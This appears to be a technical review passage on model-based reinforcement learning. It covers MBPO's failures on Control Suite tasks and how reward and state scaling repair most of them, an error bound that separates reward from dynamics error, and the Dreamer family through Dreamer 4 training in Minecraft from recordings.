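Part of the trouble was that the model predicted poorly. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil divided the size of each prediction error by the size of the correct answer, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. On Gym the error fell well below 25%. On the Control Suite tasks where the method failed, it stayed above 25%, and on the two hopper tasks it stayed above 100%.

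They then tried to repair MBPO in several ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 174 combinations of model settings, in 441 runs | No consistent improvement on either of the two tasks tested |
| Resetting the model's weights at intervals | No difference |
| Resetting the policy and Q-value networks every 20,000 steps | Beat plain SAC on two four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks |
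| Normalising the layers of the Q-value network | Reduced extreme value estimates, but MBPO still didn't consistently beat SAC |
| Replacing the learned model with the simulator itself | Learning started where it had failed, but MBPO didn't reliably beat SAC on four of six tasks |

The last row is the strongest evidence against Dyna-style methods, because a perfect model rules out model error as the cause of the poor performance. The researchers called the gap between the benchmarks fundamental and said modern techniques couldn't fix it.

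The two collections differ in ways that might matter. Unlike the Control Suite, Gym ends a trial when the robot falls and doesn't keep rewards between 0 and 1. The robots' joints also differ in stiffness and damping. In an earlier study by Voelcker and colleagues, MBPO failed on Gym's hopper when falls no longer ended the trial, but ALM still learned the task. No single difference accounted for all the failures.

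### Two causes, and a repair for most tasks

A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the failures to two ordinary choices in how MBPO trains its model. They counted seven failing tasks, one more than before.

One cause was the difference in scale between the reward and the changes in the state, which MBPO's networks learn to predict together as one list of numbers. Suppose a joint's speed typically changes by 10 and the reward by 0.1. With squared errors, a 10% mistake about the speed counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% mistake about the reward, so training does little to correct errors in the predicted reward. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero even for transitions that had earned much more. Simulated transitions made up 95% of each training batch, so the Q-values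 sank too and gave the agent little basis for choosing between actions.

The other cause was predicting the change in the state, a practice inherited from PILCO. This works well when states change slowly, but on the humanoid task it greatly increased the networks' predicted variance, which made the simulated transitions noisy. Predicting the next state directly reduced the variance.

The fix is to rescale the reward and each state variable to a common range and have the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks, three with a humanoid and two with a four-legged robot, and still performed as well as before on all six Gym tasks.

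The repaired MBPO still failed on the two hopper tasks. The reading from one of the hopper's sensors jumps when the foot touches the ground, and a Gaussian prediction, which has a single peak, describes such a jump poorly. Without that sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at making the hopper stand, but not at making it hop. Networks can represent sudden changes better than PILCO's kernel, but MBPO's networks still output a Gaussian, as PILCO's model does.

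These results overturn the claim that the failures could not be fixed. They also seem to conflict with the perfect-model test, because a repaired learned model beat SAC on most of the failing tasks, while a perfect model had often failed to beat it. The two experiments covered different sets of tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Measuring uncertainty did not prevent the failure. Two later versions of MBPO, M2AC and MACURA, filter out or penalise simulated transitions when the model is uncertain. Both failed on the humanoid task until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil applied the same repair to their models. An ensemble detects errors by how much its networks' predictions differ, but networks trained on badly scaled data can all wrongly predict a reward of zero.

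### Errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics

The collapsed rewards show that the reward model can ruin a policy even where the dynamics model is adequate. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extended the simulation lemma's approach to treat the two errors separately. For deterministic systems, the gap between a policy's return in the world and in the model is at most

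$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r (1 + L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1 - \gamma L_f (1 + L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

where ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the reward and the next state. The numbers L_f, L_r and L_π limit how strongly the predicted next state, the reward and the action can respond to a small change in their inputs. With γ at 0.9, L_f at 0.5 and the other two at 1, a reward error of 0.01 can shift the return by 0.1, while a dynamics error of 0.01 can shift it by 1.8. A wrong reward affects one step, but a wrong state also changes the steps that follow.

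The bound held in all 525 simulated tests, though in the median test it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. It applies only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, which rules out many physical systems. A cart that stays where it is unless something pushes it has an L_f of at least 1. At γ = 0.9, the policy could then change its action by no more than about 0.11 per unit change in the state, which is far too little to balance a pole.

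Timor and colleagues also showed that random reward errors do limited harm if they average zero, because the policy gradient stays correct on average and more rollouts reduce the noise. MBPO's rewards were consistently too low, and more rollouts can't remove a systematic error like that.

### Dreamer predicts a compressed state

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil named DreamerV3 as a Dyna-style method that does succeed on the Control Suite, but they didn't test which of its features account for its success.

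PILCO failed to learn from images that a separate program had compressed, because the compression did not take the dynamics into account. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer methods learn the compression and the dynamics together. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3's compressed state as a memory, which the network updates at every step, and a set of discrete random variables, which represent what the memory leaves uncertain. Other networks use this state to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the trial will continue.

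The original Dyna can't distinguish two places that give the same sensor reading. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that Dreamer works out its current state from both the latest observation and its memory. Dreamer can therefore tell the two places apart if it reached them by different routes.

The agent repeatedly collects real data, updates its model on stored trajectories, and trains its policy and value function on rollouts of compressed states, which don't require generating images. As in PILCO, real steps affect the policy only through the model.

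For each state zₜ in a rollout, the value function learns to predict a target that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives as

$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\, V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big]$$

With λ at 0, this is the one-step backup that Dyna uses. With λ at 1, it adds up all the predicted rewards in the rollout and uses the value function only at the end. Suppose all values in the five-state corridor are zero, γ is 0.9, λ is 0.95, and one rollout goes from state 1 to the goal. The targets for states 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 1, 0.86, 0.73 and 0.63. One-step backups of the same four moves, computed from the same zero values, would give a non-zero target only for state 4. A single long rollout therefore carries the reward back to earlier states, much as prioritized sweeping does by ordering its backups.

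According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), DreamerV2 reached human-level scores on Atari, and DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. In a related project, DayDreamer, a real robot used the method to learn as it moved. DreamerV3's use of a single configuration for so many tasks partly addresses the complaint against MBPO, whose standard settings worked on one benchmark and failed on another.

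But Dreamer has weaknesses too. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a new model-based method on 121 control tasks from four collections and reported that DreamerV3 often failed to converge in some of these tests. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite a comparison in which DreamerV3 beat the model-free method MR.Q on Atari, but only with a model 40 times larger.

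*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer learns a distribution over compressed states but follows only one sampled state in each rollout. It proposes following several at once, much as MC-PILCO does with its particles, so that the agent can keep competing predictions separate.

### Dreamer 4 trains without touching the environment

The latest version, Dreamer 4, appeared in September 2025. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set it the task of obtaining diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recordings of people playing. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen from the screen image alone. Training has three phases:

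1. Train one network to compress video frames and another to predict the next compressed frame from past frames and actions.
2. Add outputs to the second network that imitate the players' actions and predict rewards.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts inside the model, each starting from a recorded situation.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone. It substantially outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, using a hundredth of the data.

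Several details limit model error. The prediction network outputs clean frames directly, because an alternative training target caused small flaws that accumulated over long videos. It also receives slightly noisy versions of past frames, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own output. In the third phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates human players. The cost function for Atkeson's robot in 1997 similarly kept the pendulum's path near the demonstrated one. The penalty matters more for the game-playing agent, because it never acts in the real game and so can't detect when its model is wrong.

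The agent gathers no real experience of its own, but the method still uses real data. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the total as 2,500 hours of recordings, or more than 100 days of continuous play. The survey attributes the success of training purely in simulation to the larger model and the varied data, and lists slower simulation as the drawback. Each frame takes four passes through the network, though a single graphics processor can still run the model in real time.

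### Simulated practice for language-model agents

That survey compares Dreamer 4's recipe to the training of large language models, which also learn to predict from huge collections of human data and then improve by reinforcement learning on text they generate. In a language model, the policy and the predictive model are the same network.

Some researchers now build separate simulated environments for language-model agents that do tasks on a computer. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives examples such as Agent World Model, which supplies synthetic environments for reinforcement learning, and WebWorld, a large model for training agents that use the web.

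For such agents, judging whether an attempt succeeded can cost more than recording what happened. Timor and colleagues, who give human preference labels as an example of expensive reward data, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between observed transitions and judged rewards. When judgements are cheaper, it is best to collect more of them. Extra rollouts can compensate for random errors by a cheap judge, but if the judge consistently scores the wrong behaviour higher, the agent will learn that behaviour however much it practises.
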